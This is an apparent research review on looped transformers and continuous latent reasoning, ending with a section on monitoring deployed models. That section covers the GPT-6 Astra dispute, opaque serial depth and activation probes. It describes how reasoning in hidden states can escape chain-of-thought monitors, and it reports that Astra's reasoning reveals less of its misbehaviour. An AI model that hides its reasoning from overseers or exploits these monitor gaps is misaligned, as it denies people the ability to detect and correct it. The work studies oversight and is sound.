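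Sharma and Vu measured the average length of the final state in two models trained with a loss at each of four loops. It was 39,207 in the model with 44 million parameters and 56,051 in the one with 129 million. A penalty on length reduced these to 17 and 22. Without the penalty, the smaller model predicted text no better after four loops (perplexity 5.59, where lower is better) than after one (5.58). With the penalty, its perplexity improved from 5.22 after one loop to 5.00 after four. A flat lens trajectory can therefore mean either that the computation has finished or that the state has become too long for further updates to change its direction.

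The large drift occurs only in loops without normalisation between passes. Ouro has that normalisation, so it should avoid the drift, but its readout is also largely insensitive to the scale of the state. When Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of the published Ouro 1.4B by factors from 0.1 to 10, its prediction error hardly changed. Dense supervision might also make intermediate results harder to find, since it trains every loop to output the final token.

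### Halting gates

The loop at which a model decides to stop looks like a measure of when its reasoning ends. If a halting gate such as Ouro's gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping at loop $t$ when the model hasn't stopped before, the overall probability of stopping there, before the last loop, is

$$q_t=e_t\prod_{j<t}(1-e_j).$$

With $e_1=0.2$ and $e_2=0.5$, for example, $q_1=0.2$ and $q_2=0.4$, so a rule that stops when the total reaches 0.5 stops at loop 2.

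Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that during training the gate usually changes the states whose progress it is supposed to measure. The loss includes $\sum_tq_t\ell_t$, where $\ell_t$ is the prediction error at loop $t$ and $q_t$ is the weight the gate gives that loop, so the gate also determines how strongly each loop is trained.

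Popescu and colleagues separated learning the states from learning when to stop, using models that evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. They trained some models with fixed weights on the loops, then stopped them after training whenever the gap between the scores of the top two tokens was large enough. These models needed 1.4 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, while models trained with a simple gate needed 2.8 and models with a larger gate 3.6. When the researchers froze the states and fitted new gates, the gates worked well on the models trained with fixed weights but didn't improve the models trained with a gate. The problem was therefore mainly in the states produced by joint training.

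Results on Ouro were mixed. Across 12 combinations of model size and benchmark, a simple stopping rule based on confidence or on changes in the state was more accurate than the trained gate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. In the arithmetic models, predictions stayed uncertain for more loops on harder expressions. Stopping time can therefore indicate difficulty, but not which intermediate results the model computed.

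### Probes and the model's own verdict

A probe can sometimes classify an answer more accurately than the model does when asked about it. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tested whether looping closes this gap in four versions of Ouro. The models and linear probes on their hidden states both classified replies as safe or unsafe and solutions to mathematical problems as correct or incorrect.

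As the number of loops rose from one to eight, the models' own verdicts generally improved and the gap between them and the probes narrowed, partly because the probes got worse. By contrast, Kirin's probes for choosing the best of several answers improved over Ouro's first three loops. Chen and colleagues read from a different depth and ran Ouro well beyond its usual four loops, so their probes' decline isn't necessarily a general effect of looping.

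In a second experiment, they added vectors for 50 concepts to the state at different loops and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The models named the concept more accurately only when the vector was added in the last loop. Chen and colleagues conclude that looping doesn't yet make Ouro continuously aware of its own states. However, a vector added so near the output could raise the probability of the concept's name directly, without self-inspection. Later loops may also overwrite a vector added earlier.

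### Contrasting early loops with late ones

Contrastive decoding compares a strong prediction with a weaker one and moves further in the direction of the difference. In a looped model, the weaker prediction can come from an earlier loop. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, combine the logits of the first and last loops:

$$z'=z_R+\omega\,(z_R-z_1).$$

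Suppose the first loop gives options A and B scores of 2.5 and 0.5, and the last loop gives them 2.0 and 1.9. With $\omega=0.5$, the new scores are 1.75 and 2.6. B now ranks above A because its score rose between the first and last loops.

Without any further training, the contrast raised the score of the reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B on the 30 AIME 2024 mathematics contest problems from 61.88% to 73.33%. Gains on multiple-choice tests were much smaller, averaging between about 0.3 and 1.6 points, and came mostly from questions where the models were uncertain. Across four models, the contrast at a fixed strength added 6.4 to 13.3 points on the fifth of questions where they were least certain, and at most 0.4 points on the fifth where they were most certain.

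These results are consistent with a model that makes a rough prediction of the next token in its first loop and refines it in later ones. They don't indicate that the first loop outputs an earlier reasoning step. Liu and colleagues combine the predictions after the last loop, so the improvement doesn't show that later loops use what the lens decodes from the first.

*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) develops a similar method and examines which tokens it affects. In Huginn, most predictions became steadily more certain, but for 10% to 15% of tokens, confidence rose early and then fluctuated. These tokens were often numbers, arithmetic operators and words such as "So". Applying the method only to them raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 points when it was applied to all tokens.

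Yu and colleagues also replaced tokens in solutions that had been correct. Replacing the wavering tokens made 52.9% of the GSM8K solutions wrong, compared with 31.3% for other tokens. This is causal evidence about the written solution, where a wrong number causes errors in later steps. Causal evidence about the latent states that produced the number would require intervening on those states directly.

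## Do continuous thoughts carry the reasoning they seem to carry?

Whether continuous thoughts carry the reasoning they seem to carry depends on the task and on the model's training. On arithmetic problems, the thoughts often contain intermediate results, and accuracy usually falls without them. But models adapted from pretrained ones do almost as well without any thoughts on the logic puzzles used to support the claim that a thought can follow several paths at once.

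### How training replaces written steps

In one example problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

Coconut is first trained to write such solutions in full, and then the written steps are replaced with continuous thoughts one at a time, starting with the first. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained a GPT-2 version in which two thoughts replace each step in turn, until six thoughts come between the question and the answer. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts have no training targets of their own.

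CODI has no stages. One model learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with six thoughts, and its loss is essentially

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{written}}+\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}+\delta\,\lVert\mathrm{sg}(h_{\text{written}})-h_{\text{latent}}\rVert_1 .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{written}}$ is the prediction error on the written steps and answer, and $\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}$ is the error on the answer after the thoughts. The last term compares the hidden states of the two runs just before the answer. Stop-gradient (sg) holds the written run's state fixed, so this term moves only the latent run's state towards it. CODI also passes each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back.

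### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, to require search. In a small example, Rex is a dax, and each dax belongs to two further categories, the wugs and the zugs. All wugs are blickets, and all zugs are florps. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? A model that writes out its steps must choose between wug and zug, and zug leads to a dead end. A continuous thought could hold both. If $e$ is a category's embedding, two successive thoughts could be

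$$t_1=\tfrac12(e_{\text{wug}}+e_{\text{zug}}),\qquad t_2=\tfrac12(e_{\text{blicket}}+e_{\text{florp}}).$$

If the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, $t_2$ has a dot product of ½ with "blicket" and 0 with "gorple", so the model can answer "blicket" without choosing a path. Extending every path one step at a time is called breadth-first search, and holding several candidates in one vector is called superposition. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical paper, constructed a two-layer transformer that works this way.

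Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut does the same. They let it switch back to text after one or more thoughts and measured the probability of each category, which was spread over several categories after one thought and more concentrated after two. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category was the model's final answer, which suggests that the model had chosen its answer before any search through the thoughts.

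Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached the same conclusion by decoding each thought with the output layer. In a GPT-2 that they fine-tuned with Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start. In a GPT-2 that wrote out its steps, the next category on the path dominated until the last step. Only small models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts resembled the example above, giving the next category the highest probability and its wrong neighbours considerable probability. Even this pattern could reflect uncertainty about which single path to follow. Breadth-first search also requires the next thought to contain the successors of both wug and zug.

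Feeding a pretrained model a mixture of tokens directly doesn't produce superposition either. Soft Thinking replaces each written token with an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's output probabilities. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues swapped this average for the single most likely token in QwQ-32B, the hidden states were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.996). This is a weak test because the average was already close to one token, so they also fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. The decoded predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers. In a copy with random weights, the predictions stayed broad, so the narrowing comes from pretraining.

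### What happens without the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need their continuous thoughts by cutting latent reasoning short, inserting the marker that ends it after zero to five of the six thoughts. They used GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. On ProsQA and a second logic dataset, PrOntoQA, both Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it, depending on the model and dataset.

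Yet Coconut had done much better on ProsQA than a GPT-2 trained to answer directly (98.0% against 76.0%). To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models on the same data that could answer directly, after written steps or after continuous thoughts. On the logic datasets, direct answers were exactly as accurate as answers after Coconut's thoughts, and within 0.4 percentage points of answers after CODI's. So Coconut's earlier advantage probably came from training on written solutions.

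Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) added two controls in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. The first keeps Coconut's format and training stages but replaces the thoughts with learned "pause" tokens, so nothing is fed back. The second keeps the feedback but disrupts the schedule by drawing examples from other stages 30% of the time. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, thoughts removed |
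|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut and CODI clearly depend on their thoughts for arithmetic, but part of the drop in accuracy when the thoughts are removed may occur because the models weren't trained to answer without them. In the Llama version of the pause-token model, removing the tokens cut accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, even though those tokens had never carried anything from one step to the next. In the models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe had also trained to answer directly, using thoughts changed arithmetic accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 percentage points compared with answering directly.

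The mixed-stage model even scored higher without its continuous thoughts. Its training included fully written solutions, so it may have gone back to writing out its steps. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

On ProsQA, the exceptions are models trained from scratch, though not all of them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that removing the thoughts lowered the accuracy of four fine-tuned models by at most one point, but lowered that of a two-layer model trained from scratch from 94.5% to 13.8%. That drop is hard to interpret, because the two-layer model had learned in training to name the first category after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, it may have named an earlier category instead of failing to find the answer. A narrower 12-layer model, also trained from scratch and with about as many parameters, scored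 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without.

### Finding a trace in the thoughts

Only the arithmetic models depended on their continuous thoughts, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps in those models' thoughts. They decoded each thought into its ten most likely tokens and searched backwards from the answer for a known solution. For Carmen's problem, the top tokens at three of the positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

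In GPT-2 with Coconut, they found the dataset's solution for 54% of correct answers. This rose to 65% when they accepted alternative solutions, and to 93% when they also accepted numbers from the question as operands. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because their thoughts mostly hold results rather than operands. For comparison, they also searched for five solutions to other problems of the same length, and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. Incorrect calculations using the question's own numbers would have been a harder comparison.

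This search needs a solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, forward chaining, doesn't:

1. Take the most likely whole number at each thought as the result of a step.
2. List every sum that gives this result, using numbers from the question, earlier results and numbers decoded at the previous position.
3. Test each candidate by changing one of its operands in the question and running the model again. The decoded result should change accordingly.
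4. Work backwards from the answer and join the steps that passed.

In Carmen's problem, the decoded 40 could come from 5 × 8 or 10 + 30. If the question has 9 sudokus instead of 8, the decoded number should change to 45 if it came from 5 × 8 and stay at 40 if it came from 10 + 30.

In GPT-2 with Coconut, forward chaining produced a full trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and then miscalculates. The method also contributes to the gap because it recognises only correct arithmetic. If the model works out 5 × 8 as 42, the method may find no matching calculation. Differences in question difficulty could also contribute, since short solutions are easier to get right and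 to trace. A missing trace is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

Changing the question tests what a thought responds to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the answer depends on the decoded steps, but they cite a 2025 study by Cywiński and co-workers that provides some evidence of this for CODI. In three-step problems, the third and fifth thoughts held the results of the first two steps, and patching confirmed that the model needed them.

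### The same patterns without feedback

Aswal and colleagues used their controls to test whether such patterns come from feeding thoughts back into the model. They repeated Hao and colleagues' ProsQA measurement and found the same rise in the probability of the correct path in the pause-token model, which has no feedback. The mixed-stage model has feedback, but in GPT-2 its probability of the correct path fell at greater depth. The training schedule therefore explains the pattern better than recurrence does.

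On arithmetic, the pause-token model's positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. A GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning also yielded some correct intermediate results when the researchers forced thought positions into its input. A GPT-2 trained on neither task yielded almost none and showed no sign of search. It still attended substantially to the forced positions, so attention to a thought is especially poor evidence that the thought matters.

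These results are compatible with the traces that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found, because a transformer can compute 5 × 8 at a pause token as well as at a thought. But they mean that a decoded result can't be taken as a sign that recurrence produced it. Aswal and colleagues only checked whether decoded numbers matched a known step, which is a looser criterion than forward chaining. Applying the forward-chaining test to the pause-token model would show whether whole traces also appear without feedback.

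### Directions that change the answer

To find out where in a thought its influence lies, Aswal and colleagues computed how the loss would respond to small changes in each thought. They collected these gradients over many questions and kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared size. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the intervention on a thought $h$ is

$$h\leftarrow h+(\alpha-1)\,BB^\top h .$$

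Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the thought's component along these directions, and a value above 1 amplifies it. For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and the only direction is the first axis, $\alpha=0$ gives $(0,4)$ and $\alpha=2$ gives $(6,4)$. An equal number of random directions served as the control.

On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy, while removing random ones did not. On ProsQA, removing them made no difference, but amplifying them could still change the answer. In the Llama version of Coconut, amplifying one sensitive direction in each thought tenfold changed 93% of the answers, while amplifying a random direction changed none. These directions came from the loss on the model's own answer, and directions based on the correct answer behaved similarly. The component along the sensitive direction made up only about 1.2% of the thought's length, so multiplying it by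 ten altered the thought by roughly 11%.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that thoughts a model doesn't need can still affect its answer. This isn't true of every model, since even a hundredfold amplification changed no ProsQA answers in the Llama version of CODI. On arithmetic, strongly amplifying random directions often changed at least as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones, so only the removal result is specific to the sensitive directions there. The method also doesn't show what a sensitive direction means.

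### Steering larger models

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes the strongest case that continuous thoughts hold meaningful steps. Chang, Bai and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A linear map from the thoughts to the hidden states of written steps raised the cosine similarity between them by 0.61. Written steps from other problems would have been a useful comparison, because hidden states from different problems can resemble one another.

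They also changed the thoughts directly:

| Change to the thoughts | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all of them with another problem's thoughts | 2.5% |

The two edits to a single thought show that thoughts can steer these models. The other rows fit less well with the claim that early thoughts are "causal hubs" in a reasoning plan. Keeping the first thought prevented only about a fifth of the changes caused by removing all the thoughts. Transplanted thoughts moved the output towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, which Chang and colleagues interpret as the transfer of a plan. That result is not evidence of transfer if a random change would also move the output towards that answer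 half the time.

Similar edits during normal use raised accuracy in every combination of model, method and dataset, including StrategyQA, a test of common-sense reasoning, though only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. On GSM8k, the best edit raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with Coconut from 50.4% to 52.2%. The paper reports the same two accuracies for the validation set on which the team chose its settings, so this result may not be an independent test. The team kept those settings for the other models and datasets, and accuracy still rose.

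Chang and colleagues describe the gradient edit as raising the likelihood of the correct answer, but it is unclear whether the edit uses the test question's own answer. If it does, it doesn't improve reasoning. They also don't report testing edits of the same size in random directions, so it is unclear how much the chosen directions matter.

### Step by step, up to a point

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, traced the steps in a three-layer model trained with CODI. Its task was to update a number repeatedly:

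$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}x_t+1\pmod{50}.$$

With three inputs, the model must calculate $s_2$ before the answer, $s_3$. The logit lens decoded $s_2$ from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then corrupted $x_2$ and restored the clean activations at one position at a time. This recovered every answer at the marker before the thoughts, about 80% at the first thought and up to about 70% at the second, but none at later thoughts. Restoring a single later thought may have failed because the earlier ones still held the wrong value. The third and fourth thoughts do affect the answer. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position's attention to all the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, but leaving any one of the first four thoughts visible recovered most of the accuracy. The model completed the final step at the answer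 position, which received the last input, $x_3$, directly rather than through the thoughts.

With three updates, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more, only the last one or two were readable, even in chains of 31 updates and with up to 20 thoughts. Liang and Pan attribute this to early inputs often having little effect on the answer. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible values, so most information about earlier steps is lost. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all of it, whereas every multiplier does when the modulus is a prime such as 41. With a prime modulus, accuracy on long chains dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value became unreadable.

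The model therefore reasoned step by step on short chains, took advantage of forgetting on long ones, and struggled when the task allowed no forgetting. This pattern may not hold for word problems, which rarely have such a regular structure. The readable steps also depended on training with written solutions. The steps remained when Liang and Pan removed hidden-state matching from CODI's training, but disappeared when they also removed the written solution steps.

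### A minimum test

Most of the disagreement among these studies is between results on different tasks and models. Three of them independently found that the continuous thoughts were unnecessary for fine-tuned Coconut on ProsQA, which leaves little support for the claim that the model performs breadth-first search on that task. On arithmetic, the studies agree that thoughts can hold intermediate results.

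The findings conflict most sharply on the effect of transplanting thoughts between problems. When Aswal and colleagues copied all the thoughts from one arithmetic problem into GPT-2's run on another, the output moved strongly towards the first problem's answer. Chang and colleagues' transplants in larger models changed almost nothing. Model size may explain the difference, since Coconut's thoughts also had little effect in the Llama model that Aswal and colleagues tested. The method could also matter, because Aswal and colleagues patched hidden states inside the model and reported the result from the best layer, while Chang and colleagues replaced the vectors that enter the model.

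| Study | Largest model with trained thoughts | Comparison model | Test of necessity | Change to a thought's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 1 billion parameters | direct answers after the same training | early stopping | none; changes the question |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 1.7 billion | written reasoning | removal | none |
| Aswal and colleagues | 1 billion | pause tokens, mixed stages | removal | patching, sensitive directions |
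| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | the same model without edits | removal | edits towards an answer, no random edits |
| Liang and Pan | 7 layers | written steps or none | blocked attention | patching |

A claim that a model reasons in its continuous thoughts needs at least a matched control, a test of necessity and a targeted intervention. The control should have the same data, training stages and number of extra positions, but no feedback. Otherwise, the pattern may come from the training or the extra positions. The necessity test should use a model that has also been trained to answer without thoughts, so that an unfamiliar format can't cause a drop in accuracy. Thoughts can influence the answer without being necessary, because the model may have another way to reach it, but a claim that they improve performance requires passing this test.

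The intervention should change one part of a thought to test a specific prediction about the result, with random changes of the same size as a control. In the example with Rex, removing "wug" from the first thought should remove "blicket" from the second and stop the model from reaching its answer. Removing "zug" should remove only "florp" and leave the answer unchanged. If both predictions held, and the pause-token model failed the same test, that would be good evidence of a search over several paths.

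## What can these methods do for the oversight of deployed looped models?

Developers look for misbehaviour in language models partly by reading the models' chains of thought. Looping lets a model compute more before it writes each token, so some of its reasoning may no longer appear in the text. Overseers would then have to examine the hidden states with the probes and interventions that researchers have so far tried mainly on small models. This prospect led to a public dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

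### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, the technology publication *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". ("Neuralese" is a nickname for machine reasoning that people can't read.) Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026).

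Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. But Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied in his post that Astra loops, and OpenAI responded to Hashim's questions by referring to that post. Raschka considers looping highly likely, but points out that an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

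OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a full chapter on the subject, and InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the decline in monitorability as substantial. According to a passage from the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Publishing such results is in line with *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Pachocki (2025). Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the paper asked developers to report on monitorability.

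It is less clear whether looping caused the decline. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning as a result of better pretraining. Pachocki doesn't mention looping, though it could also increase what models can do without written reasoning.

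A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), with Pachocki among its senior authors, does include architecture. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when they predict text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. draganover (2026) makes a similar argument in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. That article came out three months after the first one and still describes Astra's looping as something reported. The trend would therefore probably exist without looping, but looping may have strengthened it in Astra.

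### Counting the steps between readable tokens

The technical question in this dispute is how much serial computation a model can do without producing anything readable. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through a computation with no readable step along it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a version in which text counts as readable and hidden states don't.

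Suppose a model has 24 layers. If each runs once, a token passes through 24 layers before the model writes the next one. If the middle 12 layers run three times instead, the token passes through

$$6+3\times12+6=48$$

virtual layers, although the model still stores only 24. Inkling 2 Mini, a model that the AI company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, has this depth. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that 12 of its 24 layers run three times per token.

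Redwood Research counts individual operations, because developers can define a "layer" in different ways. For a standard transformer with $n$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$n\,\big(4\lceil\log_2d\rceil+\lceil\log_2T\rceil+17\big).$$

The logarithms appear because a chip can add numbers in pairs, so summing 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds. With $d=4{,}096$ and $T=131{,}072$, each layer contributes $48+17+17=82$ steps.

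| Layers and loops | Stored layers | Virtual layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 24 | 24 | 1,968 |
| middle 12 of 24 run 3 times | 24 | 48 | 3,936 |
| 48 layers, run once | 48 | 48 | 3,936 |
| middle 12 of 24 run 10 times | 24 | 132 | 10,824 |

For comparison, Redwood Research found no open-source model above 17,000 among those with a written chain of thought. Each continuous thought raises the figure by adding another full pass through the model, whereas writing a longer chain of thought doesn't, because each round of writing connects to the next only through text.

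Looped models can also exceed the figure for a single token if their loops share a KV cache. Normally each loop has its own cache, so the first loop at a new token reads only what the first loop computed for earlier tokens. With a shared cache, which Huginn can use to save memory, an early loop can read the results of a late loop at the previous token, so the hidden path can grow with every token. In his statement, Pachocki doesn't specify whether the factor of two applies to one token or to a whole answer.

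### Is the problem depth or looping?

One side of the dispute holds that only depth matters and weight sharing is irrelevant. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, and may be slightly easier because shared weights limit what it can compute. The table supports the claim that it is no harder, since the second and third rows have the same depth. On this view, Pachocki's factor of two is reassuring whether or not Astra loops.

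The other position concerns how easily a model's depth could change later. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed when training begins, but a looped model's loop count may be an adjustable setting. Greenblatt objected that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a depth "dial" that was set low but that OpenAI could easily turn up. Both positions can be right, because the first only compares models at a given depth.

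Evidence on how far developers would increase the number of loops is mixed. Published loop counts have mostly fallen as models have grown, from about 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. But Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, argue for increasing depth by orders of magnitude, noting that frontier models have stayed at around 100 layers since GPT-3. They project that greater depth would make training about three times as efficient at very large scale, although they base this on much smaller experiments.

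Redwood Research's proposal would address Greenblatt's objection. Redwood considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important number, but also recommends tracking the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and perform well. Developers can calculate depth before training starts, but they can't test monitorability that early. Redwood estimates that even doubling depth through looping equals years of ordinary growth in depth.

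Depth is still only a rough guide to what a model can conceal. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, argues that a limit on depth offers little protection unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds of layers is not meaningful. If he is right, GPT-4's depth was never a safe baseline, and a depth within a factor of two of it is little evidence of safety. Tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning would then be more informative than its depth.

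### Tests on Inkling 2 Mini

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports such tests. The company also released a research model with a variable loop count, and ran the tests on it because it allows a cleaner comparison between depths.

The main measure is the time horizon without a chain of thought, which is the longest task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. The research model's horizon was 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers and 37 seconds with three. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that this horizon has doubled roughly every year for frontier models. The two extra passes therefore had about the same effect as 14 or 15 months of general progress.

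The observed 2.3-fold increase in the horizon is less than separate layers might have added. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, but notes that the experiments behind it had several confounders. If the research model loops the same 12 of 24 layers as Inkling 2 Mini, three passes double its depth, and the estimate would predict a sixfold increase. Looped layers may add less than new ones, so opaque serial depth could overstate the effect of looping.

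On a benchmark of serial reasoning, the research model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. This is direct evidence for Greenblatt's worry, at least for a model trained with a variable loop count. Looping did not improve the research model's scores on tests of factual knowledge.

With more loops, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and its scores on agentic sabotage tests showed no upward trend. The shorter reasoning could still make oversight harder, because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Legible text can also leave out steps that the model completed in its hidden states.

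However, shorter reasoning isn't always a sign of hidden reasoning. Raschka notes that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and attributes this to stronger models making fewer mistakes, though this comparison doesn't involve looping. Looped models also don't always write less than other models. Inkling 2 Mini used about 38% more output tokens than Qwen3.8 27B to reach the same score on Artificial Analysis' index.

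### Reading the hidden states instead

If the chain of thought becomes less informative, developers could monitor activations as well. Pachocki hopes to combine the two by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI doesn't yet use white-box methods other than chain-of-thought monitoring, but is investing more in alternatives.

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe trained on runs with and without some behaviour, such as deceiving a user. During use, it gives each token a score

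$$m_t=w\cdot h_t+b,$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at loop $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. A score above a threshold sends the run to a person or another model for review. In an ordinary transformer, the developers choose a layer. In a looped one, they also have to choose a loop.

A monitor can start with the last loop, whose output goes on to the rest of the model, but reading only that loop could miss information that was present earlier, because small looped models sometimes overwrite correct intermediate results. If a model has three loops, the monitor can read all of them. With dozens, it could concentrate on the early ones, since the states in many such models hardly change later on.

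One probe can read several loops only if the same direction carries the same information in each. In Ouro, Kirin's probes worked well on the first loop when trained on the last, but less well on the last when trained on the first. Developers should therefore train probes on several loops and test every combination of training loop and reading loop. There are nine combinations for three loops and 100 for ten.

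They would also have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the loop count, since Chen, Liu and Shao's probes tended to get worse as Ouro ran for more loops. Changes in the state's length can cause a simpler failure. If the length doubles between loops and the direction stays the same, $w\cdot h_t$ doubles too, and a harmless run may cross the threshold. Normalising the state first prevents this, but also removes any information the model encodes in the length.

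Probes need very little computation. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, one probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, and a probe at each of the 48 virtual layers brings the total to about 197,000. Inkling 2 Mini uses 5.4 billion weights per token, counting a weight again each time it is reused, so all 48 probes would add less than 0.01% to its arithmetic.

Storage is a bigger problem if reviewers want to examine the states later. At two bytes per number, 48 vectors take about 393 kilobytes per token. Inkling 2 Mini averages about 152,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index, so the states for one task would take about 60 gigabytes. Keeping one vector per loop would reduce this to 3.7 gigabytes, but the text itself takes less than a megabyte. Probes that run live and save only their scores avoid this, but reviewers can't then apply a new probe to an old run.

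False alarms add to reviewers' work. If each of three probes wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and any one of them can trigger a review, up to 3% of harmless runs could be sent to reviewers. Developers can set a stricter threshold for the combined monitor, but it will then miss more real cases.

Probes are trained on labelled runs, and those labels may be the hardest thing to replace if chains of thought become unreadable. A readable chain of thought makes it much easier to tell whether a model misled a user deliberately or by mistake. Developers who expect to need activation monitors therefore have a reason to build and test them while the written reasoning is still informative. Before relying on a probe, they can patch its direction at a chosen loop to test whether the model uses that direction. Outside researchers can run these tests on Inkling 2 Mini and its variable-loop version, whose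 weights are public, but only OpenAI can run them on Astra.
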